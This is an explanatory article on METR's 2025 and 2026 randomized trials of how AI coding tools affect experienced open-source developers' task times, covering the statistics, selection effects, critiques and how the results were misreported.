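# METR's developer productivity trials and how the spread of AI tools undermined the second one

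## How AI's effect on developers' speed is measured

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems and their risks. In the first half of 2025, it ran an experiment to measure how AI tools affect the time skilled programmers take to do their ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported that the programmers took 19% longer when they could use the tools. METR began a second, larger experiment in August 2025. On 24 February 2026, it announced that the new data were unreliable and that it would change the experiment's design (METR, 2026). The main problem was that a growing number of developers would not take part if it meant working without AI.

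Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses their models for free and has piloted risk assessments with several, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Why METR wants the number

METR studies programmers because it is worried about AI research and development (R&D), much of which consists of writing software. If AI tools make the people who build AI much faster, better models arrive sooner, and those models may make the researchers faster again. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate could fit into months. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists tracking this acceleration as "a top priority". The recruitment notice for the first trial accordingly gave some preference to developers whose code related to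 AI research.

Uplift is the gain in a person's productivity from having AI tools. METR treats developers' uplift as one input to the larger estimate. Research also requires ideas and computing time for experiments, so a laboratory whose programmers work twice as fast won't necessarily make discoveries twice as fast.

Programmers' own estimates of how much faster they have become are hard to trust, though collecting them would cost far less than running an experiment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and concluded that the staff survey in it gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and its earlier experience that such answers are poorly calibrated.

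Developers' estimates of how much an AI tool speeds them up may have little to do with their experience of using it. In a 2022 experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Afterwards they asked participants how much it had raised, or would have raised, their productivity. Developers who had used Copilot estimated a 35% gain on average, and so did those who had worked without it and had only watched a one-minute video. Both groups considerably underestimated the measured gain, whereas developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed.

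### The missing comparison

Nobody sees the same task done both with and without AI under the same conditions. A developer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without AI, because if she fixed it again she would already know the answer.

Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't is a poor way to measure its effect on speed, because the two groups also differ in other ways. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 82% of Microsoft developers with shorter service had adopted Copilot by the end of the study period, against 72% of those with longer service. Comparing users with non-users would therefore partly compare newer employees with longer-serving ones. Comparing tasks done with AI to tasks done without it has a similar flaw, because developers use AI on the tasks that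 suit it.

A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning the treatment at random. In METR's trials, a developer first describes a task she already plans to do. A random draw with even odds then makes the task either AI-allowed, meaning she may use any AI tools she likes or none, or AI-disallowed, meaning she may not use generative AI. Hard tasks, dull tasks and tasks done on a bad day are therefore equally likely to fall in either condition. With enough tasks, the average time in the AI-disallowed condition can estimate how long the AI-allowed tasks would have taken without AI. Other researchers randomize people instead of tasks, by the same logic.

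Random assignment can still produce uneven groups. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google that randomly split 96 engineers into two groups of 48. In the group with AI, 44% of the engineers spent five or more hours a day on coding work, compared with 28% in the group without. A difference of that size could have arisen by chance, but heavy coders were also faster at the task, so some of the AI group's advantage may have come from having more of them. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured and calculate how much chance might have affected the result.

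A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in a result. It is a range around the measured value, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. After adjusting for coding hours, seniority and previous use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, with an interval from about 40% less time to 3% more. The estimated gain is sizeable, but the trial was too small to rule out no effect. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many participants.

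The interval accounts only for chance, not for selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those outside it. Suppose a bus company asks passengers on board how long they waited. The survey misses everyone who gave up and walked, so the average wait looks shorter than it was. Surveying ten times as many passengers would narrow the interval, but the average would still be too low.

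Random assignment does not correct for who enters a trial, because it happens after they have entered. If a bus company randomly chose which passengers got a new timetable app, it would learn how the app affects people who take the bus, but not how it affects people who walk, who may be the people it would help most. METR's second trial had this kind of problem because some developers and tasks never reached random assignment.

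### Two ways of stating a speedup

Becker and colleagues report their result as the change in completion time:

change in completion time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative value means developers were faster with AI. At −50%, tasks take half as long when AI is allowed, and at +100% they take twice as long. METR calls negative values a "speedup" and positive ones a "slowdown", and concedes in a footnote that this is "a mild abuse of language", since both words refer to rates but the measure is of time.

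The speedup factor expresses the same result as a multiple:

speedup factor = 1 ÷ (1 + change in completion time)

METR's two trials produced three main estimates, one from the first trial and two from the second.

| Group of developers | Change in completion time | A job of 100 minutes without AI takes | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | 119 minutes | 0.84x |
| Second trial, newly recruited | −4% | 96 minutes | 1.04x |
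| Second trial, returning from the first | −18% | 82 minutes | 1.22x |

The percentage change in completion time and the speedup factor nearly agree for small effects but diverge for large ones. Cutting the time by half gives a factor of 2x, and cutting it by 90% gives 10x. The change in completion time cannot fall below −100%, while the factor has no upper limit. Converting a confidence interval swaps its ends, so a range from −38% to +9% becomes 0.92x to 1.61x.

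Peng and colleagues wrote that developers with Copilot finished "55.8% faster", meaning that they took 55.8% less time (71 minutes with the tool and 161 without). That is a speedup factor of about 2.26x. A reader who took "55.8% faster" to mean 1.56x would underestimate the gain in speed by more than half.

### What studies before 2025 found

Most experiments on AI coding tools before METR's found that the tools helped, often by a lot. These earlier tools were simpler than those of 2025 and after. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot worked mainly as an autocomplete that proposed the next lines for the programmer to accept or ignore.

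Peng and colleagues' 56% figure comes from 95 freelancers they hired through Upwork, an online job platform, in May and June 2022. All of them were asked to write a toy HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript. They could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in time was 21% to 89%. The average covers only the people who finished, 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without. If those who gave up would have been slow, the comparison probably understates how much time Copilot saved on this task.

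Paradis and colleagues wanted a task closer to everyday work. In the summer of 2024 they gave their Google engineers ten files with 474 lines of code and asked them to use the company's internal systems to add a service that records messages from an invented product. Engineers with three AI features switched on took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the rest. That is 16% less time before the adjustment that produced the 21% estimate.

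Both are fixed-task experiments, in which every participant does the same task, set by the researchers. This makes the timing precise, but the task may not represent ordinary software work. Becker and colleagues object that a basic HTTP server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the text AI models train on, which would overstate the AI's benefit. This objection applies less to the Google task, but the engineers were working on code they had not seen before, with a clear goal and a limit of about three hours. Paradis and colleagues themselves point out that real problems often have no obvious or definitive solution. An AI tool may also help more with unfamiliar code than with code a developer has maintained for years, but neither trial could test this.

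Field studies track developers doing their normal work rather than invented tasks. They usually count items recorded by version control software, which developers use to keep track of changes. A project's code and associated files are stored in a repository. Developers save their work in small steps called commits and submit a pull request to propose a particular set of changes to the repository. A colleague typically reads the proposal and may ask for corrections before the changes go in.

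Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to Copilot, or gave some teams access earlier than others. Many developers with access did not use it, and two weeks into the Microsoft experiment only 8.5% of those with access had signed up. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on developers who took up the tool because they had received access. Their weekly completed pull requests rose by an estimated 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

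Pull requests are a natural unit of work, but developers can submit more of them without getting more done. Becker and colleagues point out that a developer with AI may split one change into several smaller requests. Other field studies counted commits or lines of code, and lines are even easier to inflate, since AI can write longer code that does the same thing. Cui and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable, and they found that reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of requests after developers adopted Copilot, which would be unlikely if many of the extra requests were padding. At Accenture, however, a smaller share of attempts to compile code succeeded. The results also depended on the measure. Across the companies with data, commits rose by 14% and the number of times developers compiled their code rose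 by 38%, both with wide margins of error. A figure such as "26% more output" therefore measures pull requests, and converting it into time saved requires an assumption that the experiments did not test.

METR designed its 2025 trial to avoid both weaknesses. Developers worked on real tasks from repositories they already knew. They wrote down each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so splitting it up or writing more lines could not by itself count as a gain. Taking part in such a trial is more demanding than having one's pull requests counted, because developers have to accept working without AI on about half of their tasks. It can be hard to keep people away from a tool they have heard good things about. The Microsoft experiment had already ended earlier than planned, in April 2023, after developers in the group without Copilot began asking for it.

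## The first trial, February to June 2025

METR paid the 16 developers in its first trial $150 an hour for work they already planned to do. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the results reflect the AI tools available then.

### How the trial worked

METR looked for participants through its professional networks, on Reddit, and among recent contributors to popular projects on the code-hosting website GitHub. Becker and colleagues report that 51 people answered a first survey. METR kept about 20 who had a substantial record on their project and time to take part, and several of them left early for reasons unrelated to the trial.

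The remaining 16 had worked on their repositories for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits each. Their projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

Each developer began by listing real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked them to break up anything that would take more than two hours. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed for that task. Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

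The developers did their tasks in any order. They usually recorded their screens, submitted each change for review, and reported how many minutes of active work they had spent before and after the review. In one task, a function that splits text into sentences was returning every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that a fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

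For the AI-allowed tasks, METR gave most of the developers a subscription to Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and taught them the basics in a half-hour call. Cursor could answer questions in a chat window, and its agent mode could search the repository, edit files and run commands. Developers mainly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were then among the best available.

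METR checked a sample of the recordings to see whether developers followed the rules. Developers used AI in about 84% of the sampled recordings where it was allowed, and in 3 of the 54 where it was not. METR had removed one developer for widespread cheating and left that person's tasks out of the results. The few remaining violations can't explain a slowdown, since using AI in both conditions would only make the times more alike.

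### Why developers listed their tasks first

If the developers had chosen each task after learning whether they could use AI, they might have saved tasks that suit AI for when it was allowed and picked short, familiar ones when it wasn't. METR could not then have separated the effect of AI from the differences between the tasks.

Developers gave their forecasts before the coin flip. A developer who already knew that she would have to work without AI might have given a more pessimistic estimate. Because the forecasts could not depend on the condition, METR could use them to measure how difficult each task was.

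### From the raw times to 19%

The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average than the AI-disallowed ones. METR's headline figure is 19%, mainly because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance, but it makes AI look slower than it was. METR corrected for it with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant:

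log T = a + b·AI + d·log(F) + error

T is the time the task took, including any revisions after review. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. METR chose the values of a, b and d that best fit the 246 tasks.

The constant a sets the general level of the times. The term d·log(F) accounts for difficulty. If d is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long, and if d is smaller, actual times rise less steeply than forecasts. The error term covers everything else that made a task quicker or slower than expected, such as a bug that turned out to have a simple cause. The coefficient b is the average difference in log T between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast.

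Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so b describes a proportional change. This suits tasks that range from minutes to hours, because a 10% delay counts equally on a short task and a long one. METR calculated the change in completion time as e^b − 1, so a b of about 0.174 gives +19%. METR's 95% confidence interval, from +2% to +39%, corresponds to values of b from about 0.02 to 0.33.

By a rough calculation, the harder tasks account for most of the drop from 34% to 19%. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, 116 to 106, gives about 1.22, or a 22% increase. The rest of the drop probably comes from using logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long tasks.

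METR also found a slowdown when it analyzed the data in other ways. On tasks with full recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own time reports. The closeness of these figures makes it unlikely that developers misreported their times in a way that favored one condition.

The time spent on revisions is less certain. Becker and colleagues write that 27 tasks had not gone through review by the end of the trial. For these they filled in the average revision time, 15 minutes for AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes for AI-disallowed tasks. In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a guide to the public data for statistics students, Reinhart (2025) writes that METR began recording revision times only halfway through the trial. If so, the totals contain more filled-in values than the paper suggests. This probably matters little,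 because revisions were a small part of the work. When METR filled in an hour for one condition and nothing for the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

The small number of developers is a bigger limitation. The standard calculation treats the 16 developers as fixed and estimates how much chance in assigning tasks could have changed the result. When METR used a method that also accounts for the chance of recruiting a different 16, the interval widened somewhat. Since the original interval already starts at +2%, the evidence that developers like these were slower with AI is weaker than the evidence that they were not much faster.

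### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the coin flips, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. In a survey after the trial, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. At that rate, a job that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 80 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate was 119 minutes.

Outside experts were further off. METR described the developers, the repositories and the design to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result. It offered most of them up to $50, and some up to $100, depending on their accuracy. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

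The gap between perceived and measured speed is more certain than the slowdown itself. Even if the true effect were at the bottom of the interval, +2%, the developers' estimate of −20% would be far too optimistic. METR (2025) says it considered leading with this gap, partly because it suspected the slowdown might not hold for future models or other ways of working. It led with the slowdown anyway. METR's staff had recently published evidence that AI could complete software tasks that take people one to two hours, and many of them expected rapid progress. If they were overestimating AI, playing down a result that contradicted their expectations would have misled readers.

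The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones), so they could generally tell long tasks from short ones. They could also roughly rank tasks by how much AI would help, although they overestimated the savings throughout. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers forecast the largest savings, a third or more of the time, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

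Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, works on GPT-NeoX, a program for training language models. He was among the quarter of developers whom AI sped up, and he told the newsletter Engineering Enablement that he was shocked to learn that it slowed developers down on average. Anthony thinks people overestimate the gain because using AI is fun. After fixing a stubborn bug with its help, they remember that it was more pleasant than struggling alone and forget how long it took. He also describes a sunk-cost problem, in which a developer who has spent half an hour failing to get usable code from a model is tempted to spend another half hour trying. To avoid this, he stops after about ten minutes and writes the code himself.

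Another participant, who was working through a backlog on a project of about a million lines, also found that AI felt faster than it was. Two of the developer's AI-allowed tasks, forecast to take 30 minutes and an hour, each took more than four hours. One was to write many similar tests. Getting the agent to do all the work became a kind of game, more enjoyable than typing the tests, but the agent kept failing to follow the project's conventions despite many examples in neighboring files. The developer had to check its work constantly and rewrite the instructions. The developer also warned against drawing conclusions from single tasks, since some forecasts were badly wrong without AI too.

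### Where the time went

METR had people label a sample of the screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. After removing those with technical faults, cheating or large mismatches with the reported times, it analyzed 74 recordings covering 84 hours.

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, about 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. The share of time with no on-screen activity also rose somewhat. Newman (2025), who discussed the results with METR's researchers before publication, adds in *Not So Fast* that testing and debugging took roughly the same number of minutes in both conditions. Developers saved time writing code, but they lost more than that to prompting, waiting and checking.

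These figures may not describe the slowest tasks well. METR labeled shorter recordings first to get through more of them, and its researchers told Newman that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the breakdown.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They judged five likely to have contributed and six unlikely, and could not decide about the other ten.

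One of the five factors is the developers' over-optimism about AI. Nobody had to use AI, so developers who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped, and the trial should then have found no slowdown. Most did not notice. Over-optimism explains why they kept using AI, but other factors must explain why it slowed them down.

The developers' long experience with their repositories is a likely reason for the slowdown, because it left AI less to contribute. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated their own experience as high, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. AI could be very useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in version control) thought that a task involving them would have taken three hours more without AI. This may partly explain why earlier trials, in which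 programmers worked on code new to them, found that AI saved time.

The repositories were also hard for AI to work in. They were about ten years old on average and very large, and developers reported that AI sometimes made unwanted changes in unrelated parts of the code. Much of what a maintainer knows about such a project is not written down. For example, a line that looks unnecessary may handle an unusual case in old data that the model has never been shown. METR counts size and unwritten knowledge as separate causes, though an old, large project usually has both.

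The last of the five is that AI's output was often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code they used, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One reported wasting at least an hour on an attempt with AI before undoing everything and starting again by hand.

The evidence for each cause is weak. The trial's 246 tasks are barely enough to establish the overall effect, and dividing them into groups makes the estimates much less precise. With 21 explanations to check, a few would seem to fit by chance. The researchers call this part of their analysis "speculative" and advise against relying on any single piece of evidence in it.

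If they are broadly right, the slowdown depended heavily on the setting and the date. A new project in unfamiliar code would remove several of the causes, and better models would weaken others. METR had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to these repositories without help, although they left out documentation and tests or broke the style rules. Newman notes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that can work through many steps with little supervision, were so new that none of the participants had adopted them. The 19% slowdown therefore reflects the tools of early 2025, and it soon became outdated. METR's later estimate for the developers who returned for the second trial was −18%.

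### Objections to the result

Many critics thought the developers had too little practice with Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 56% of them had never used it before, and suggested that the results mainly reflected a steep learning curve. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper, replied that some earlier trials had found large gains among people with no more experience of their tools than these developers had. Over 90% of the developers had used language models before, and most knew the editor Cursor is based on. Rush also argued that developers with a great deal of AI experience might have become worse at working without it, which would make AI seem to help them more even if it were no better.

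The trial's data give the learning-curve theory little support. The slowdown was about the same when METR excluded up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks each developer did, and it did not shrink over the first 50 hours with Cursor. Critics often cited the one developer with more than 50 hours, whom AI had sped up by roughly 25%. After the paper appeared, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and the estimate for the two together is about zero. As Rush conceded, some skills may develop only after hundreds of hours of use, which the trial couldn't test.

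Developers may also have used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study about it, although METR had told them to use it only as much as they found helpful. According to Newman, developers who said they had used AI as normal accounted for 70 of the 246 tasks. Those who had been experimenting with it accounted for 119, and those who had used it as much as possible accounted for 57. The normal users had a smaller slowdown, but AI did not speed them up either. Overuse may therefore explain part of the slowdown, but not all of it.

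Another possibility is scope creep, which means doing more than the task required. Developers described their tasks in advance, but the descriptions varied in detail, and a developer with AI might add tests or features that she would otherwise have skipped. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on AI-allowed tasks, though Becker and colleagues note that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Developers who reported scope creep also had a smaller slowdown than those who did not, which is the opposite of what one would expect if scope creep caused the slowdown. The researchers told Newman that when they read through the changes, they saw at most a slight tendency toward more tests and comments. Some of the extra time may still have gone into better work, since people are not reliable judges of whether they did more than they had to.

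Some critics also worried that hourly pay gave developers no financial reason to hurry. METR had considered paying a bonus for each finished task, but decided that this would tempt developers to split up their work or lower its quality. Developers were paid hourly both with and without AI, so the pay could explain the slowdown only if it slowed them more when they had AI, for instance by making them more relaxed about waiting for it.

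METR also could not rule out that task order affected the results. If developers tended to do the AI-disallowed tasks when they were fresh and leave the AI-allowed ones for later, working with AI would look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this.

Finally, developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, which suggests that they got some benefit from it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, while another noticed no difference. This does not cast doubt on the measured times, but a programmer who takes 119 minutes instead of 100 and is less tired afterwards may get more done over the whole day. METR timed only single tasks, so the trial could not show whether this happened.

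### Early signs of selection

Becker and colleagues warn in the paper that programmers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to sign up, because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. This problem, called developer selection, later undermined the second trial. It occurs when people who expect the most from AI decline to join a trial or drop out of it. If they also gain the most from AI, a trial without them will underestimate its benefit. No one raised the issue with METR during recruitment, but people who were put off by the rules may not have replied.

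Developers can also hold back particular tasks (task selection). After the paper came out, one participant wrote that they had left some tasks off the list because the tasks seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant had also left off large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe in advance, even though AI might have helped more with them. Listing tasks before the coin flip does not prevent this, because the developer still decides what to list. Since participants could roughly predict where AI would help, they could hold back the tasks on which it would have saved the most time.

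METR could measure non-completion, where a developer submits a task, learns its condition and never finishes it. If developers had given up mainly on the hardest AI-disallowed tasks, the remaining ones would have been easier, making AI look slow in comparison. Three developers left 7 AI-disallowed tasks unfinished, and four left 6 AI-allowed ones. These numbers are small and nearly equal. Among developers with no such tasks, the slowdown was 21%, close to the main result.

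Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. A task might be too hard only without AI, so METR asked about this and reviewed the dropped tasks itself. It found no sign that developers had dropped tasks because AI was not allowed.

In early 2025, most developers who joined the trial were willing to work without AI on tasks randomly assigned to that condition. By the end, one had changed their mind and told METR they would be unlikely to join a future trial, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.

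## The second trial and the announcement of February 2026

METR began its second trial in August 2025 to find out how AI's effect on developers was changing as the tools improved. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results on 24 February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, a post on METR's website. The raw figures suggested that AI now saved developers time, but METR no longer trusted the trial to measure how much.

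### What changed from the first trial

METR again randomized whether developers could use AI on each task they submitted, but much else about the trial was different.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Projects | Large, mature repositories | 143 repositories, some of them small or new |
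| AI tools | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Newer tools, with coding agents in wide use |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |

METR (2026) recruited the 47 new developers from a wider range of projects than before. Some were smaller or less mature, and some were more "greenfield", with little existing code to work around. The size and unwritten conventions of the repositories in the first trial had probably contributed to the slowdown. The new mix covered more of the variety in open-source work, but any difference from the first trial's result might come from the projects instead of the tools.

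The developers were again experienced, with a median of ten years. They contributed about 15 tasks each on average, similar to the first trial, so nearly all the additional data came from having more developers. This reduced a weakness of the first trial, whose result depended more on the habits of a few individuals.

Developers' tools had also changed. None of the first trial's participants had adopted Claude Code or Codex, but the use of such agents spread among open-source developers during 2025. *AI coding tools and productivity* (2026), a research roundup from the website Vibehackers, describes the second trial's models as "Claude 4, GPT-5-era". While waiting for an agent, some developers now worked on an unrelated task or ran several agents at once, which made it hard for them to report how long any one task had taken.

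METR cut the pay by two-thirds, from $300 to $100 for a two-hour task, the average length in the first trial. METR thinks the lower rate made some developers less willing to work without AI, but attributes most of their reluctance to higher expectations of the tools.

### The raw estimates

Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

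Both intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. If they are 95% intervals, like those in the first trial, chance alone would produce a result at least as far from zero as −18% about one time in six, and one at least as far from zero as −4% more than half the time.

The trial did not show that AI was useless either, since the returning developers' confidence interval extends to a 38% cut in completion time. That interval is about twice as wide as the new recruits', probably in large part because only ten developers returned.

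The estimates are only weak evidence that AI helped the returning developers more than the new ones, perhaps because they had more practice. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the estimates for two groups with the same true effect would differ by at least this much about three times in ten.

The groups differed in other ways. The ten returning developers had already spent one trial doing about half their tasks without AI and were willing to do it again, so they may not be typical even of the original 16. The new recruits brought more small and new projects. If METR was right about what caused the slowdown in the first trial, AI should have helped more on those projects, but the recruits' estimated gain was smaller.

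The difference between the two trials is harder to attribute to chance. If the trials were independent and the true effect was the same in both, a change at least as large as the one from +19% to −18% would occur roughly one time in forty. Something probably did change, but it may not have been only the tools. Six of the original developers did not return, so the two figures describe different sets of people. METR also paid less, and more developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. To isolate the effect of better tools, METR would have had to keep the people, the kinds of tasks and the pay the same.

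### What METR concluded

METR wrote that the data gave "an unreliable signal" of how AI tools currently affected productivity. It mainly attributed this to which developers took part, a selection effect that probably made the measured gain too small.

METR thought AI had "likely" sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. But because of the selection effects, METR called the trial's data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase".

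METR reached the first of these judgments from conversations with the participants. Although its own earlier trial had shown that developers are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, someone who always overestimates the gain can still notice that the tools have improved. The raw figures had also shifted in AI's favor, and the missing developers and tasks would tend to hide a gain. Together these are reasonable grounds for thinking that AI had become more helpful, but not for estimating by how much.

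METR also described its estimate as a likely "lower-bound" on AI's true effect on these developers, because the missing tasks and people probably made AI look less useful than it was. The returning developers could still have saved less than the estimated 18% of their time, since chance could have made the estimate too favorable, and the interval included a 9% slowdown.

METR said it would change the design of the study and look for other evidence in the meantime.

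### An outside reanalysis

METR released the data from both trials for others to examine. On 14 March, the blogger TFD (2026) posted *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. TFD wanted to know whether AI helped much more with some tasks, or some developers, than with others. If it did, a trial that missed the cases where AI was very useful could find only a small average gain.

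TFD started with the same kind of regression as the first trial. Across the whole sample, the estimated speedup was a 6% reduction in time.

TFD did not give confidence intervals. Averaging METR's two published estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, also gives about −6%, with a rough interval from −16% to +5%, so even the pooled data are compatible with no effect. An automatically generated summary below TFD's post attributes the 6% to METR, but METR reported the two groups separately.

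To compare tasks, TFD used the forecasts that developers had made before the random draw. If a developer expected AI to save at least 60 minutes, TFD classed the task as having a large predicted saving. The regression then had two extra terms:

log T = a + b·AI + c·L + g·(AI × L) + d·log(F) + error

T, AI and F mean the same as in the first trial's regression. L is 1 for tasks with a large predicted saving and 0 otherwise. The coefficient c allows tasks with large predicted savings to take more or less time than their forecasts alone would predict. The coefficient g allows AI to have a different effect on those tasks. AI's effect is e^b − 1 on tasks with small predicted savings and e^(b+g) − 1 on tasks with large ones.

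TFD estimated a speedup of 5% on tasks with small predicted time savings and 12% on tasks with large ones. This fits the first trial, where developers also had some idea of which tasks AI would help with, and supports METR's concern about task selection.

The evidence is weak, however. TFD first tried using the predicted saving in minutes, got odd results, and then chose the 60-minute cutoff after some experimenting. Higher cutoffs seemed to produce bigger differences, and TFD wanted an estimate that leaned toward large speedups. Choosing a cutoff this way tends to exaggerate the difference.

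Because the cutoff is in minutes, it also partly separates long tasks from short ones. A predicted saving counts as small if AI is expected to cut a task from 50 minutes to 5, but large if it is expected to cut one from 600 minutes to 540. A percentage cutoff would have reversed these classifications.

TFD compared developers with a mixed-effects model, which allows general speed and response to AI to vary by developer. Each developer had about 15 tasks, split between the two conditions, so one unusually quick or slow task could distort that person's result. The model reduces this distortion by using the whole group's data to pull individual estimates toward the group average.

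In this model, the overall speedup was 7%, and the highest estimate for a single developer was 25%. Luck may have contributed to the 25% figure, since it was the highest of several dozen.

TFD estimates what the trial might have found if no developers had stayed out or held back tasks. METR had reported that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks. TFD assumes that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, and that AI would have helped in these missing cases about as much as it did in the most favorable cases in the data.

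The calculation went roughly as follows:

- For the missing tasks, TFD added the seven-point difference between 5% and 12% to the overall speedup of 6%, which gives 13%. The average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%.
- For the missing developers, TFD began with the highest individual estimate, 25%, and added the same seven points to get 32%. The average of these is 28.5%.
- The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%. TFD's own answer was 20%.

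The assumptions are meant to favor a large speedup. A developer who withheld only one task out of twenty would count among the 30% to 50% in METR's survey, so the survey does not imply that half of all tasks were missing. It is also unlikely that most of the missing developers would match the best result in the trial. TFD says none of the figures is a personal best guess.

Even under these assumptions, AI would cut task time by only 20%, making developers 1.25 times as fast. That is well below the "very high speedups" that METR says some developers report for themselves. The true reduction could be larger, because TFD could only extrapolate from tasks that developers had submitted. If developers held back jobs that AI could finish in a tenth of the time, the submitted tasks might contain no evidence of those speedups.

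### How others reported the results

METR had warned readers not to trust its two published estimates as measures of AI's effect, but some writers repeated an estimate without the warning. On 4 April, the blogger Rob Bowley (2026) responded in *METR’s developer productivity research* to posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. "That's not what the article says," he wrote, explaining that METR considered the data too compromised to give reliable results.

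Writers who mentioned the problems could still make the 18% sound too certain. *AI coding tools and productivity* tells readers that METR considered the results unreliable, but it reports that AI "produced an 18% speedup" among returning developers without giving the confidence interval. It adds that the new recruits' 4% is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but so is the 18%.

*Coding was never a bottleneck*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, gives both intervals and notes that the estimates are probably too low. But it describes the first estimate as an "18% improvement in speed". Taking 18% less time is a 22% increase in speed, and the interval does not establish that speed increased at all. The article also says METR concluded that controlled measurement had become nearly impossible, but METR objected to this design and planned further controlled experiments.

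The minus signs also caused confusion. In *The Perception Gap*, the developer Dan Walsh writes that −18% and −4% "looked similar on the surface" to the earlier result. They mean the opposite, since they represent time saved and the first trial's +19% was extra time. METR's wording probably added to the confusion, because it described "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could take for a slowdown. Walsh otherwise explains the selection effects well and quotes METR's warning about weak evidence.

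Others continued to cite the original slowdown as if it described current tools. METR had already said in August 2025 that it worried readers would overgeneralize the result and conclude that AI tools were not useful. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the trial studied tools from February to June 2025.

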